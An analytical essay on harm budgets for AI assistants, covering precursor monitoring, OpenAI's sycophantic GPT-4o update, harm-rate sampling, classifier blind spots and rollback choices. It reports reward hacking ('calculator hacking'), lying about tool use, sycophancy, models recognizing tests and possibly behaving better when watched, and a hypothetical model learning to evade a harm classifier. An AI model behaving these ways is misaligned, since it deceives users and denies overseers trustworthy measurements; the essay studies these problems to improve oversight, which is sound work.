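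Separate classes prevent a developer from offsetting a leak against a month with few wrong answers, which a single pool like the one in *The CASE Framework* would permit. Severity weights, as in *Evaluation Blindness*, only make the leak count for more. They also require an exchange rate between classes, and the mining data show how uncertain such a rate can be. Moore and colleagues' numbers imply that about 25 near misses predict a fatal accident as strongly as one permanently disabling injury. Their own estimate is about 83, because they divided one percentage by another, although odds ratios multiply. Controlling for hours worked and other accidents lowers the correct figure to about 16.

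Whether the same accidents support the triangle also depends on how researchers sort them. Under the mine regulator's categories, injuries with no lost workdays predicted deaths slightly better than injuries with lost workdays, but not after Yorio and Moore controlled for hours. When the categories were based on total days lost, the risk rose steadily with severity.

Sorting cases by outcome also underrates serious faults that happen to cause no harm. If an assistant sends a file of medical records to the wrong address and nobody opens it, the case falls into the lowest class, even though the same fault could cause severe harm next time. A developer can avoid this by sorting cases according to what could have happened, and by limiting precursors, which are events or conditions that make a severe harm more likely without yet causing one.

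Nolan shows how to turn a rule about an outcome into a rule about its precursor. "Don't lose user data" is hard to act on until data has been lost, so she replaces it with a requirement to keep at least three copies of critical data. Engineers can check the number of copies continuously. Losing one of the three harms nobody and leaves time to restore it, and a company could budget perhaps ten minutes a month with only two copies. In the quota incident, a rule that no pending allowance may fall below a service's current use would have given Google several weeks to respond, if Google had measured that use correctly.

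Precursors can reveal the risk of a rare disaster before it happens. Suppose that B's disaster happens only when two safeguards fail in the same month, and that each fails independently in 10% of months. Both fail in 1% of months, as before, but at least one fails in 19%. Engineers would therefore see a failed safeguard in about 92% of years, compared with 11% for the disaster itself. They could set a budget for failures of a single safeguard and stop the system when that budget ran out. But if the safeguards share a flaw that disables both at once, B can go from normal operation to disaster without warning.

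The company also has to watch the right precursors. Researchers have used Heinrich's idea to improve the monitoring of precursors on railways, according to *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents*. In the mining data, roof falls make up 73% of the events without injury but cause only 9% of deaths. Powered haulage, which includes vehicles and conveyors, makes up less than half a percent of those events but causes 29% of deaths. The reporting rules probably explain much of the gap. A mine must report an unplanned roof fall even if it hurts nobody, but the list of reportable events does not include a truck narrowly missing a worker. A limit on reported near misses would therefore keep managers focused on roof falls, although powered haulage kills more people.

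STPA is meant to find precursors that nobody has thought to report, but engineers still have to imagine them. Marklund and colleagues object to patching proxies in advance because there are too many possible failures to list, and that objection applies here too. For a severe harm with no known precursor, a developer can still limit how many people the system reaches. If only 1% of B's users have access to it, a disaster would harm about 1,000 people instead of 100,000. But a month's trial at that size would reveal the flaw only 1% of the time, so after a clean trial the developer would have to either keep the restriction or accept the original risk.

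## Measuring harm when the system optimizes a proxy

When a server can't answer a request, it usually returns an error code, which the monitoring system counts. Harm from an AI system seldom leaves such a record. *Evaluation Blindness* includes the case of an Air Canada chatbot that told a grieving passenger he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that didn't exist. The request would count as a success under an error budget because the passenger got an answer. A Canadian tribunal later found the airline liable.

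The paper's title is its term for this problem. A measurement is blind to a failure if it gives the same reading during the failure as it would for a healthy system, and no other measurement in use shows the difference. The blindness is incidental if nobody has installed an available check, such as comparing the chatbot's claims with the airline's policies, and structural if no available signal could reveal the failure. Of the paper's 36 verifiable public incidents, 53% were silent, meaning they came to light only through an audit, complaint or manual review. The share for AI failures in general could be quite different, because undiscovered failures can't appear in a collection of public incidents.

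Harm from optimizing a proxy is harder to notice than the chatbot's false answer about fares. That answer barely changed the airline's metrics, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's feed example, the designers' metrics improve as the harm grows.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This happened to OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second of OpenAI's two postmortems, says the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

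OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and how much users like the response. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

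The update then did well in almost every test. It generally scored well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, and the small number of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges A/B tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so thumbs ratings were both a reward in training and part of the evidence that training had worked. Such a test can't show whether training on thumbs ratings has made those ratings misleading.

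Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, and the company had no launch test for it, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' unease and good metrics, and it launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI wasn't strictly blind by the definition in *Evaluation Blindness*, because the testers' unease was a signal, though it wasn't quantified like the signals in favor of launching. A harm budget would have helped only if it already counted sycophancy. Otherwise the update would have used none of the budget in testing, and the policy would have allowed the release.

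OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

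Only about two of those days came after the discovery. OpenAI could roll back quickly because the old version was only a few days out of date, unlike the one in Tipton and Bramley's scenario. Restoring the old model removed the harm but did not correct the proxy. In August, more than three months later, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had trained specifically against sycophancy. If GPT-5 counts as the working correction, the repair took months, and the rollback kept the harm from lasting that long.

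OpenAI's first postmortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction may be a better proxy, but it takes longer to measure, and a four-week error budget needs measurements sooner. A budget that short would be useless for harms that take years to appear.

Willison (2025), a software developer who had found the first postmortem thin, likened the second to a good outage postmortem. An outage postmortem would normally include an estimate of the impact, but neither of these includes an estimate of how many responses were sycophantic or how many people they hurt, although 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Nobody outside the company could therefore calculate how much of a harm budget the episode would have used, even in hindsight.

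Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said it would treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality issues as reasons to block a launch. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and committed to blocking launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. This seems a sensible response, but it differs from an error budget because a tester can now help stop a launch without anyone having calculated how much harm the new version would do.

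OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports later measurements. On an offline test, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. It is reassuring that the results from real users are at least as good as those from the offline test. But OpenAI gave only the relative fall for real users, and checking against an error budget requires the actual rate. If 4% of GPT-4o's responses were sycophantic, a 69% reduction would leave 1.24%, which exceeds a limit of 1%. If the original rate was 0.4%, the remaining 0.12% would be well within that limit.

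### People in distress and harm from the model

Social media companies published harm rates before AI developers did. YouTube estimates what share of views go to videos that break its rules, and Meta publishes similar prevalence figures for its platforms. Both have people review samples to produce these figures. The rates measure how often users see prohibited material, whether or not it harms them.

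The figures in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) are further removed from harm. OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the shares hadn't changed, each of the two 0.15% groups would include about 1.35 million people.

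Most of these people would presumably be in distress even if ChatGPT answered every message perfectly or didn't exist. Suppose that 10,000 people in distress write to a chatbot, that it responds badly to 300 of them, and that 100 of those end up worse off than they would have been with a good response. The chatbot harmed 100 people, but counting users in distress gives 10,000 and counting bad responses gives 300. If the error budget limited the number of users in distress, a developer could meet it by turning away people who need help. Emotional attachment is a harder case, because the model's behavior can create it.

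OpenAI did measure bad responses, but again published only the change. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% in conversations about severe mental health symptoms, 65% for self-harm and suicide, and about 80% for emotional reliance. On a set of deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the share of such responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%. Hard test cases can therefore show a larger improvement than users get. OpenAI warns that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

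Actual rates appear in work by a team at OpenAI. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations and had another model grade the latest response in each. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.4 by having it rewrite responses that GPT-5.2 had given. Some of their results, as incidents per 100,000 responses, were:

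| Type of violation | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

These rates are the closest indicator here for a harm budget because they count what the model did rather than measure its users' state. One of them tracks calculator hacking, in which the model exploits a proxy by using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies this as reward hacking. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI was tracking it by GPT-5.4, but the rate still tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The rate of responses that broke the rules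 on emotional reliance rose about two and a half times, despite a forecast of a slight fall.

The sample leaves out a good deal of ChatGPT's use. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with attached files, and they also left out temporary chats, business accounts and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Their grader labels only the latest response, so it could miss harm that builds up over many individually acceptable replies. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to help the chatbot itself detect risk that emerges over time. Williams and colleagues also didn't check what happened to the users afterward.

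Sampling real use still seems much better than relying on tests. OpenAI's usual tests of prohibited content consist of prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by at least half. Those tests predicted the direction of change in seven of these cases, and the simulated deployment predicted it in 12. For extremist content, all four models scored perfectly on the usual tests, but the real rate rose from 0.8 per 100,000 responses with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4.

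Models can also recognize tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was real or a test, it correctly identified at least 98.9% of the conventional tests they tried and mistook only 5.4% of real conversations for tests. A model that can tell the difference may behave better when it is being tested.

One drawback of real rates is that they fluctuate. For the typical category, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it did between models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. A developer with a four-week budget could exceed it without releasing a new model, and would then have to work out whether anything had gone wrong.

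### How many clean cases a limit requires

Suppose a developer reviews n randomly chosen conversations and finds no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/n. The same calculation gives the 299 clean months needed for system B.

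In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) calculate that a type of failure has to occur in about 3 in 100,000 conversations (0.003%) for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of containing at least one example.

To show that harm is rarer than 1 in 100,000, a developer would need about 300,000 clean cases. At a minute each, reviewing them would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. If the reviewers find a single harmful case, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the required sample grows to roughly 474,000. If they recognize only half of the harmful cases they read, they would need to review 600,000 cases even if they found no harm. These figures also assume that the cases are independent. If a harm depends on who the user is, 300,000 conversations from 10,000 people provide less evidence about it than the same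 number from 300,000 people.

Finding a kind of harm that nobody has defined yet is harder still. Williams and colleagues assume that their audit will catch a new type of misbehavior only if it appears at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 responses, 3/n would be 0.0004%. Their assumption, together with an allowance for up to ten new types, raises the lowest rate they can be confident of detecting to nearly 0.003%, about seven times higher.

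OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure known types of behavior that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that sends a billion messages a day, a harmful behavior at that rate could produce 5,000 harmful messages a day. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For severe harms, sampling therefore can't replace monitoring precursors and limiting access, which a developer would do for a class of harm with a budget of zero.

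### When the flagged rate hides a doubling of harm

People can't read enough conversations, so developers use classifiers, which are programs or models that flag the ones likely to be harmful. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it doesn't flag.

If 0.1% of conversations are harmful and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%, then out of 100,000 conversations it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged rate is 0.59%, nearly six times the true rate of harm, and only about 15% of the flags are correct. OpenAI makes the same point about its own figures, noting that even a highly accurate test for a rare disease can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

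A developer could live with that if the flagged rate at least rose and fell with the harm. But suppose that harm doubles to 0.2% and the classifier's sensitivity falls by half, to 45%:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 200 |
| Harmful and flagged | 90 | 90 |
| Harmless but flagged | 500 | 499 |
| Harmful and missed | 10 | 110 |
| Share flagged | 0.59% | 0.59% |

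The flagged rate hasn't changed, but the classifier now misses 11 times as many harmful conversations. The burn rate of an error budget based on flags would stay the same, so no alert would go off.

The indicator can also rise when harm hasn't. If specificity slips from 99.5% to 99.4%, the flagged rate rises to 0.69%, close to the 0.68% the developer would see if harm had doubled and the classifier hadn't changed. A freeze or rollback on that evidence might be a response to a drop of 0.1 percentage points in the classifier's specificity.

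The standard correction for such errors is to subtract the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, then divide by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. In the original example, (0.59% − 0.5%) ÷ (90% − 0.5%) gives the correct figure of 0.1%. After the change, it still gives 0.1%, half the true figure, unless someone has remeasured the classifier's sensitivity.

### When the harm indicator becomes a proxy

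Sensitivity could fall by accident, for instance because users start talking about new subjects. It could also fall because the developer is optimizing against the classifier. Suppose the developer penalizes the model in training whenever the classifier flags a response, while another reward still favors responses that please users. The model might learn to avoid obvious flattery but still agree with people in ways the classifier doesn't recognize. If the classifier then catches 10 harmful conversations instead of 90 and misses 100 instead of 10, total harm rises by 10%, but the developer reports progress because the flagged rate falls from 0.59% to 0.51%.

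OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. Nothing in its figures suggests that the model merely learned to hide its sycophancy, and the fall in sycophancy among real users is some evidence that it didn't. But OpenAI doesn't say, in its section on sycophancy, whether the grader that supplied the reward also produced the results. If it did, the results miss the same kinds of sycophancy that the reward missed.

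One remedy is to keep at least one measure out of training. If the score used as a reward improves and the held-out measure doesn't, the model is probably exploiting the score. But the held-out measure becomes less reliable as teams use it to choose between models. A team that builds 20 versions of a model and releases whichever does best on the held-out measure is also optimizing for it, though less strongly than training would.

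A developer can also improve the indicator without changing the model, by changing the definition of what it counts. Suppose the limit for emotional reliance was 20 per 100,000 responses. GPT-5.4, at 32.1, would have been well over it. A new definition that excluded 40% of those cases would lower the rate to 19.3 without making any user better off. Developers can have honest reasons to revise a definition, and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as it refines its categories. But outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer revised a definition to make it more accurate or to get under the limit.

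It helps to fix the definitions in advance and in public. Williams and colleagues registered their categories, measurement period and scoring rules before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, but before looking at the results, they changed their forecasts and registered the change. They later found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a mistake that favored their method. With the corrected figures, they had no evidence that their forecasts were better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. Readers can see all this because the earlier versions are on record. The team also recalculated GPT-5's old test results after its graders changed, to make them comparable with newer ones. A developer that redefines a harm could do the same and publish both series for a while.

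To find out whether a classifier has lost sensitivity, people have to read conversations it didn't flag. In the example, about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful before the change and about 11 in 10,000 afterward. Reviewers could read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations each month and raise an alarm if they find two or more harmful ones. They would raise a false alarm in about 4% of months before the change, and they would catch the change in its first month about 84% of the time. Reading 3,000 conversations takes one person a week or two, far less work than reading the 300,000 needed to establish a very low rate.

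The audit assumes that reviewers can recognize harm. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. The audit's results on these subjects would therefore be less certain than calculated.

Outside measurement avoids the developer's incentive to choose a flattering definition of harm, but outsiders lack access to private user conversations. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older versions of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. They had newer models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehavior with OpenAI's private figures. On average, the public estimates were within a factor of about three of OpenAI's.

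An error of that size matters a lot for a budget. If the limit is 10 per 100,000 and the outside estimate is also 10, the true rate could easily be 3 or 30. In most categories, outsiders could catch a developer that understated its harm tenfold, but they couldn't tell whether it was just inside its limit or well outside. The errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most closely tied to agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) than for the rest. Developers could also train on a public collection.

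In October 2026, OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, as reported in The Indian Express article *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Fewer than 2% of teenagers used it for more than three hours without a break, and in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the user stopped or paused within five minutes. These figures measure use, and a teenager could be harmed in a ten-minute conversation. Outsiders can instead test the product directly.

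On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published a test of the safeguards in the version for teenagers. Its researchers set up more than a dozen accounts and held conversations about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. The system often alerted parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that much of the testing may have happened before then. Common Sense Media answered that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert.

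A dozen or so accounts are enough to show that a safeguard can fail, but far too few to show how often it does. OpenAI could estimate the rate from its own records by taking a random sample of real teenage accounts in which such conversations occurred and reporting how many of the parents received an alert in time. It would have to draw the sample from all such accounts, not just those its system had flagged, or it would leave out the cases the system missed.

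## A harm budget for an AI assistant, worked through

Counting harm accurately protects nobody unless the developer reduces the harm once its budget runs out. Most published budgets for AI systems give more detail on how to calculate the budget than on what to do when it runs out.

### Existing proposals

*The CASE Framework* has one of the clearer responses. Its rule that agents lose autonomy as the budget runs down takes the form of an equation:

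autonomy at time t = g(budget remaining at time t)

The company can choose any function g under which autonomy never rises when the budget falls. With a budget of 100 failures in 20,000 decisions, it might require approval for payments once 50 failures remain and for every decision once none remain. If a person spent two minutes on each approval, 20,000 approvals would take 667 hours. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which proposes an "autonomy budget" for agents that write software, therefore treats human attention as a limited resource alongside money and risk.

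None of the three studies in *The CASE Framework* tests this rule. They classify 62 documented failures, 22 software tools and 35 company deployments. All 35 deployments score in the lowest of five maturity levels, while budget-controlled autonomy belongs to the highest. The scoring counts a practice as missing when there is no public evidence of it, so some companies may do more than their scores show. The paper reports running a mechanism for each of its principles but gives no results for the budget.

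*Evaluation Blindness*, which allows customer-facing systems 5 severity-weighted failures per 1,000 requests, sets the limit at 1 for critical decisions such as granting credit, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. It calculates how much of the budget a system has used as follows:

share used = weighted failures ÷ (requests ÷ 1,000) ÷ limit

A system is "healthy" when it has used less than 50% of its budget, "elevated" from 50% to 80%, "warning" from 80% to 100%, and "breached" above that. In the paper's example, a credit assistant handles 100,000 requests in a month and has one critical failure and one high-severity failure, for a weighted total of 5. The paper's table lists its budget use as 50% and its status as "warning". But the formula gives 5%, which is "healthy", and even 50% would be only "elevated".

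The mistake makes the limit look much stricter than it is. A critical failure has a weight of 3, so the credit assistant could have 33 critical failures and no others in a month without breaching its budget. The paper also doesn't specify what a company must do when a system reaches each label. A second engineer independently sorted 20 incidents to test the classification of failures, but the budget was not tested.

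The website Delegation Risk measures harm in dollars. It multiplies the probability of each harm by the damage it would do and adds up the results. In its example, an AI research assistant has an expected cost of $1,770 against a monthly budget of $2,000. The largest item is $1,000 for deploying buggy code, based on a 5% chance of $20,000 in damage. The website gives a total of $671 after adding a check that catches 99% of malicious code, but that figure leaves out the $1,000 for buggy code. Including it brings the total to $1,671, so the check saves $99.

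Delegation Risk's *Quick Reference* tells users to block an action and escalate if the risk exceeds the budget. It suggests a budget of at most $100 a year for systems that could cause a catastrophe. A system with a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing $100 million in damage would fit that budget because its expected cost is $100 a year, so using expected cost can make the risk of a rare disaster look small.

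*Quantified Risk Budgeting*, on the Delegation Risk site, draws on finance, nuclear safety and economics. It calls for independent verification, generous safety margins, incentives to report honestly, and rules for dividing a budget among components and combining their risks. It describes verification as the weakest link for AI and reports no test of the approach. Gooen says in *About This Site* that he wrote the site with substantial help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as an experiment in technical writing. The site acknowledges that whether its approach works in practice depends on the implementation.

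Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, put a price only on harms whose price can be defended, such as a refund issued by mistake, and subtract those costs from the value the system delivers. They cap the probability of severe harms, such as a dangerous clinical error, and no amount of value can make up for exceeding the cap. This avoids the exchange rates that severity weights require. But they describe the limits for their five kinds of deployment only in words, from "moderate" for a research assistant to "extremely low" for severe errors in a hospital.

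The most informative test is a simulation in *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) of a company with fifty AI agents that buy supplies. Each order can be worth up to $50,000, and the company tolerates $250,000 of exposure to losses it can't recover. When a supplier's prices jump, many of the agents buy at once. Although every order was within the $50,000 limit, the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs and ended at 2.4 times the tolerance on average. Mohammadi then gave the agents a shared budget. Before each order, the software made a cautious estimate of the loss and refused the order if it would take the total over the tolerance. With the shared budget, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance.

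Mohammadi also tried a circuit breaker that halts all the agents once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when they were observed instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when they took as long to appear as the burst of buying lasted. A harm budget for a chatbot works like the circuit breaker, because the developer can't tell in advance which replies will hurt someone. Charging in advance is more practical for agents whose actions have a known cost, though the estimates have to be good. When the software charged half the correct amount, 32% of runs exceeded the limit.

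*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop a single agent, using a running record of the harm it has done. The paper tests the method by replaying tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on AI agents. The method keeps the average recorded harm below a chosen limit as long as future tasks and behavior resemble those used to calibrate it. A change to the agent's reward, which is a likely source of proxy-driven harm, could break that condition.

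### An assistant with a budget of 28,000

A hypothetical assistant has 10 million conversations a day. Its developer allows 1 harmful conversation in 10,000 over a rolling 28 days, or 28,000 in 280 million. The harm is moderate, such as advice that costs someone a little money. Normally, 500 conversations a day are harmful, so the 28-day total is 14,000 and half the budget remains.

The developer then adds a reward based on users' ratings, and the model learns to agree with people who are about to make a mistake. Harmful conversations rise to 8,000 a day. As each of these days replaces an ordinary day of 500 in the rolling total, the total grows by 7,500. The remaining budget of 14,000 runs out in about 1.9 days.

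If the developer could count the harm as it happened, the burn rate of 8 would set off one of Google's standard alerts in about four hours, after about 1,400 harmful conversations. More realistically, people would read a random sample. A sample of 10,000 conversations a day would normally include one harmful conversation every other day, and about eight a day after the change. An alarm that went off at four harmful conversations in a day would catch the fault on its first full day about 96% of the time and give a false alarm less than once a year. At a minute per conversation, reading the sample would take 21 people working full time.

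Now suppose the developer acts at the end of the second day, and engineers need another 14 days to correct the reward and retrain the model. The table compares four things the developer could do in the meantime. For the option of switching off a feature, such as the assistant's memory of earlier chats, suppose that 6,000 of the 8,000 harmful conversations depend on that feature.

| Response from day 3 | Harmful conversations during the repair | Highest 28-day total | Back within 28,000 |
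|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze launches only | 112,000 | 134,000 | Day 43 |
| Switch off one feature | 28,000 | 50,000 | Day 35 |
| Roll back to the old version | 7,000 | 29,000 | Day 29 |
| Shut the assistant down | 0 | 29,000 | Day 4 |

With a launch freeze alone, four times the budgeted number of harmful conversations would get through during the repair, because the harm comes from the model people are already using. Freezing launches suits a service whose new releases keep causing faults. A freeze might speed up the repair by freeing engineers from other work, but even if it halved the repair to seven days, 56,000 harmful conversations would get through, which is still twice the budget.

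Rolling back suits a fault caused by one recent change, provided the previous version was healthy. The repair period has 7,000 harmful conversations, the same number the old version would have produced anyway. However, the rolling total stays at 29,000 until the first bad day leaves the window on day 29. For almost four weeks, the policy blocks every launch even though the assistant is causing harm at half the allowed rate. If the developer had rolled back a day earlier, the total would have peaked at 21,500 and would not have triggered a freeze.

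A rollback also takes time. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. If the developer here moved users back evenly over day 3, there would be about 4,250 harmful conversations that day instead of 500. Engineers also have to restore everything that changed. *The CASE Framework* recommends reverting code, prompts and policies together. It reports that, on platforms its authors operated, rollbacks and circuit breakers stayed useful only when people regularly practiced using them.

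Sometimes there is no healthy version to go back to. The old one may be too far out of date, or the harm may have grown because people started using the assistant for something new. The developer can then reduce exposure by switching off a feature, limiting who has access or requiring approval for certain actions. *Quantifying Automation Risk in Financial AI* gives a formula that explains why this can help before anyone has fixed the fault:

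expected loss = chance of a failure × chance that the failure causes harm, given the level of automation × expected severity of the harm

Suppose an assistant sends payments for its users, and every mistaken payment does harm. If users must approve each payment and they catch three quarters of the mistakes, the assistant makes mistakes as often as before but does a quarter of the harm.

Shutting the assistant down prevents all further harm from it, but also prevents 140 million conversations over the 14 days, nearly all of them harmless. Abbas and colleagues would compare the value of options only after ruling out those that break a hard limit. By that rule, the developer should prefer the old version to a shutdown, because the old version's rate of harm is acceptable and people can still use the assistant. A shutdown makes sense when no available version is acceptable, or when the harm belongs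 to a class with a limit of zero.

The shutdown also exposes a flaw in stating the budget as a rate. The number of harmful conversations in the window falls back to 28,000 by day 4. But the total number of conversations falls as well, so the harmful share rises from 1.04 in 10,000 to 1.57 by day 16 and doesn't return to the limit until day 30. The developer would therefore recover a day later under a rate by shutting down than by rolling back, even though shutting down does less harm. A budget stated as a fixed number avoids this problem, and it doesn't grow when the assistant gains users.

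An error-budget policy for this assistant would therefore have to require immediate rollback or reduced exposure, preferably at the first reliable alarm, before the budget runs out. A freeze could then protect the repair from new faults.

### If the model keeps learning from users

The comparison assumes that the faulty model stays the same during the repair. Suppose instead that the assistant retrains every night on users' ratings, and that each update increases harmful conversations by 10%, starting from 500 a day. The daily number passes 1,000 on day 8. The 28-day budget runs out on day 18, when there are about 2,780 harmful conversations.

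No single update stands out as the cause, and undoing the latest one would prevent only about 250 harmful conversations a day. To get back below 1,000 a day, engineers would have to restore the day 7 version, if they had kept it.

If the same growth continued through a 14-day repair, there would be another 86,000 harmful conversations. Stopping the nightly training but keeping the latest model would reduce that to 39,000. Stopping the training and restoring the version from day 7 would reduce it to 14,000. So while a system is still optimizing a faulty proxy, the developer has to stop that training, whatever else it does. A freeze written for software might not cover the nightly training, because nobody decides to launch each update, so the policy has to count automatic updates as launches.

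Users of the faulty versions gave higher ratings to the behavior that did the harm, so engineers who restore the old model and then train it on those ratings may reproduce the fault. They need to set that data aside until they have corrected the reward.

Abbas and colleagues say that an assistant must change at several speeds. It may need to remember a user's preference tomorrow and follow a new company policy next week, while keeping abilities that its developer checked last month. They argue against retraining the model for every change. If the assistant stores preferences separately, engineers can restore an older model without losing them. But the stored notes can also preserve the fault's effects. If the faulty model recorded that a user dislikes being contradicted, the restored model will read that note. *The CASE Framework* recommends labeling shared notes with their origin and an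 expiry date, which would help engineers find and remove those written while the model was faulty.

### Before work resumes

Under Google's example policy, launches resume when the service is back within its objective. The assistant that was rolled back reaches that point on day 29, whether or not anyone has corrected the reward. By day 30 half the budget is available again, and the policy would let the developer relaunch the same faulty reward. If engineers finished a sound correction on day 16, an ordinary freeze would keep it from users for almost two more weeks. The rolling total measures past harm, so it can't show whether the next version is safe.

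It would be better to decide when to bring back the corrected model using evidence about the correction. Engineers should be able to explain what went wrong and show improvement on a measure they did not use in training. They can then give the corrected model to 1% of users. Those users would have 100,000 conversations a day, of which about 5 would be harmful if the correction worked and 80 if it did nothing. If it did nothing, reading 10,000 of the day's conversations would reveal the fault about 96% of the time.

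Showing that the new model meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 takes far more reading. Finding no harm in 30,000 conversations would give 95% confidence, but a model as good as the original would pass that test only 22% of the time, because 30,000 of its conversations would normally include one or two harmful ones. A fairer test would be to read 300,000 conversations and allow up to 20 harmful ones. A model as good as the original would pass about 92% of the time, and one exactly at the limit less than 4%. The trial would produce enough conversations in three days, but reading them would take 5,000 hours.

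*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents what it calls an efficient way to estimate how likely a model is to produce harmful outputs. A developer could use it to screen a model before the trial. Neither that estimate nor a three-day trial would catch harm that builds up over months, so the developer would have to keep the new model at 1% for longer to detect it.

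Launches unrelated to the fault need a different rule, since there is little reason to hold them all until day 29. In Mohammadi's simulation, agents that had used up the shared budget could do almost nothing until it refilled. Letting an authority approve up to 50 actions per period restored activity after the burst to 93%, but added $75,000 of exposure, or 30% of the company's tolerance. The approvals went into a separate, audited account and did not enlarge the budget. The assistant's developer could likewise approve an unrelated launch on day 10 and record that it was over its limit at the time.

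### Harm that falls on a few people

The budget of 28,000 is used up whether 28,000 people have one harmful conversation each or 1,000 people have 28 each. The assistant can also stay within budget while working badly for one group. Suppose that people who use one less common language account for 1% of conversations, or 100,000 a day, and that they have all of the usual 500 harmful conversations a day. Their rate is 50 in 10,000, fifty times the limit, while the assistant as a whole uses only half its budget.

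*Evaluation Blindness* recognizes the issue but leaves it out of its budget formula, which uses only severity. The paper classifies each failure by how widely the damage spreads, from a single request to the general public, and recommends measuring results separately for different groups of users.

A developer could adapt the structure of Mohammadi's budget, in which each purchase must fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. A harm budget could count each harmful conversation against limits for the person, the group and the whole service, and require action when any limit is reached. With a limit of 1 in 10,000 conversations, the language group's budget would be 280 harmful conversations in 28 days, and 500 a day would use it up in about 13 hours. The developer could then withdraw the assistant in that language, or add human support, without changing the assistant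 for everyone else.

Reviewers can check the group limit by random sampling. If they read 10,000 conversations a day for 28 days, they would see about 2,800 from the language group, of which about 14 would be harmful. At the permitted rate, they would expect to see none or one. They would need to record the language of each conversation, and the developer would have to think of checking that group.

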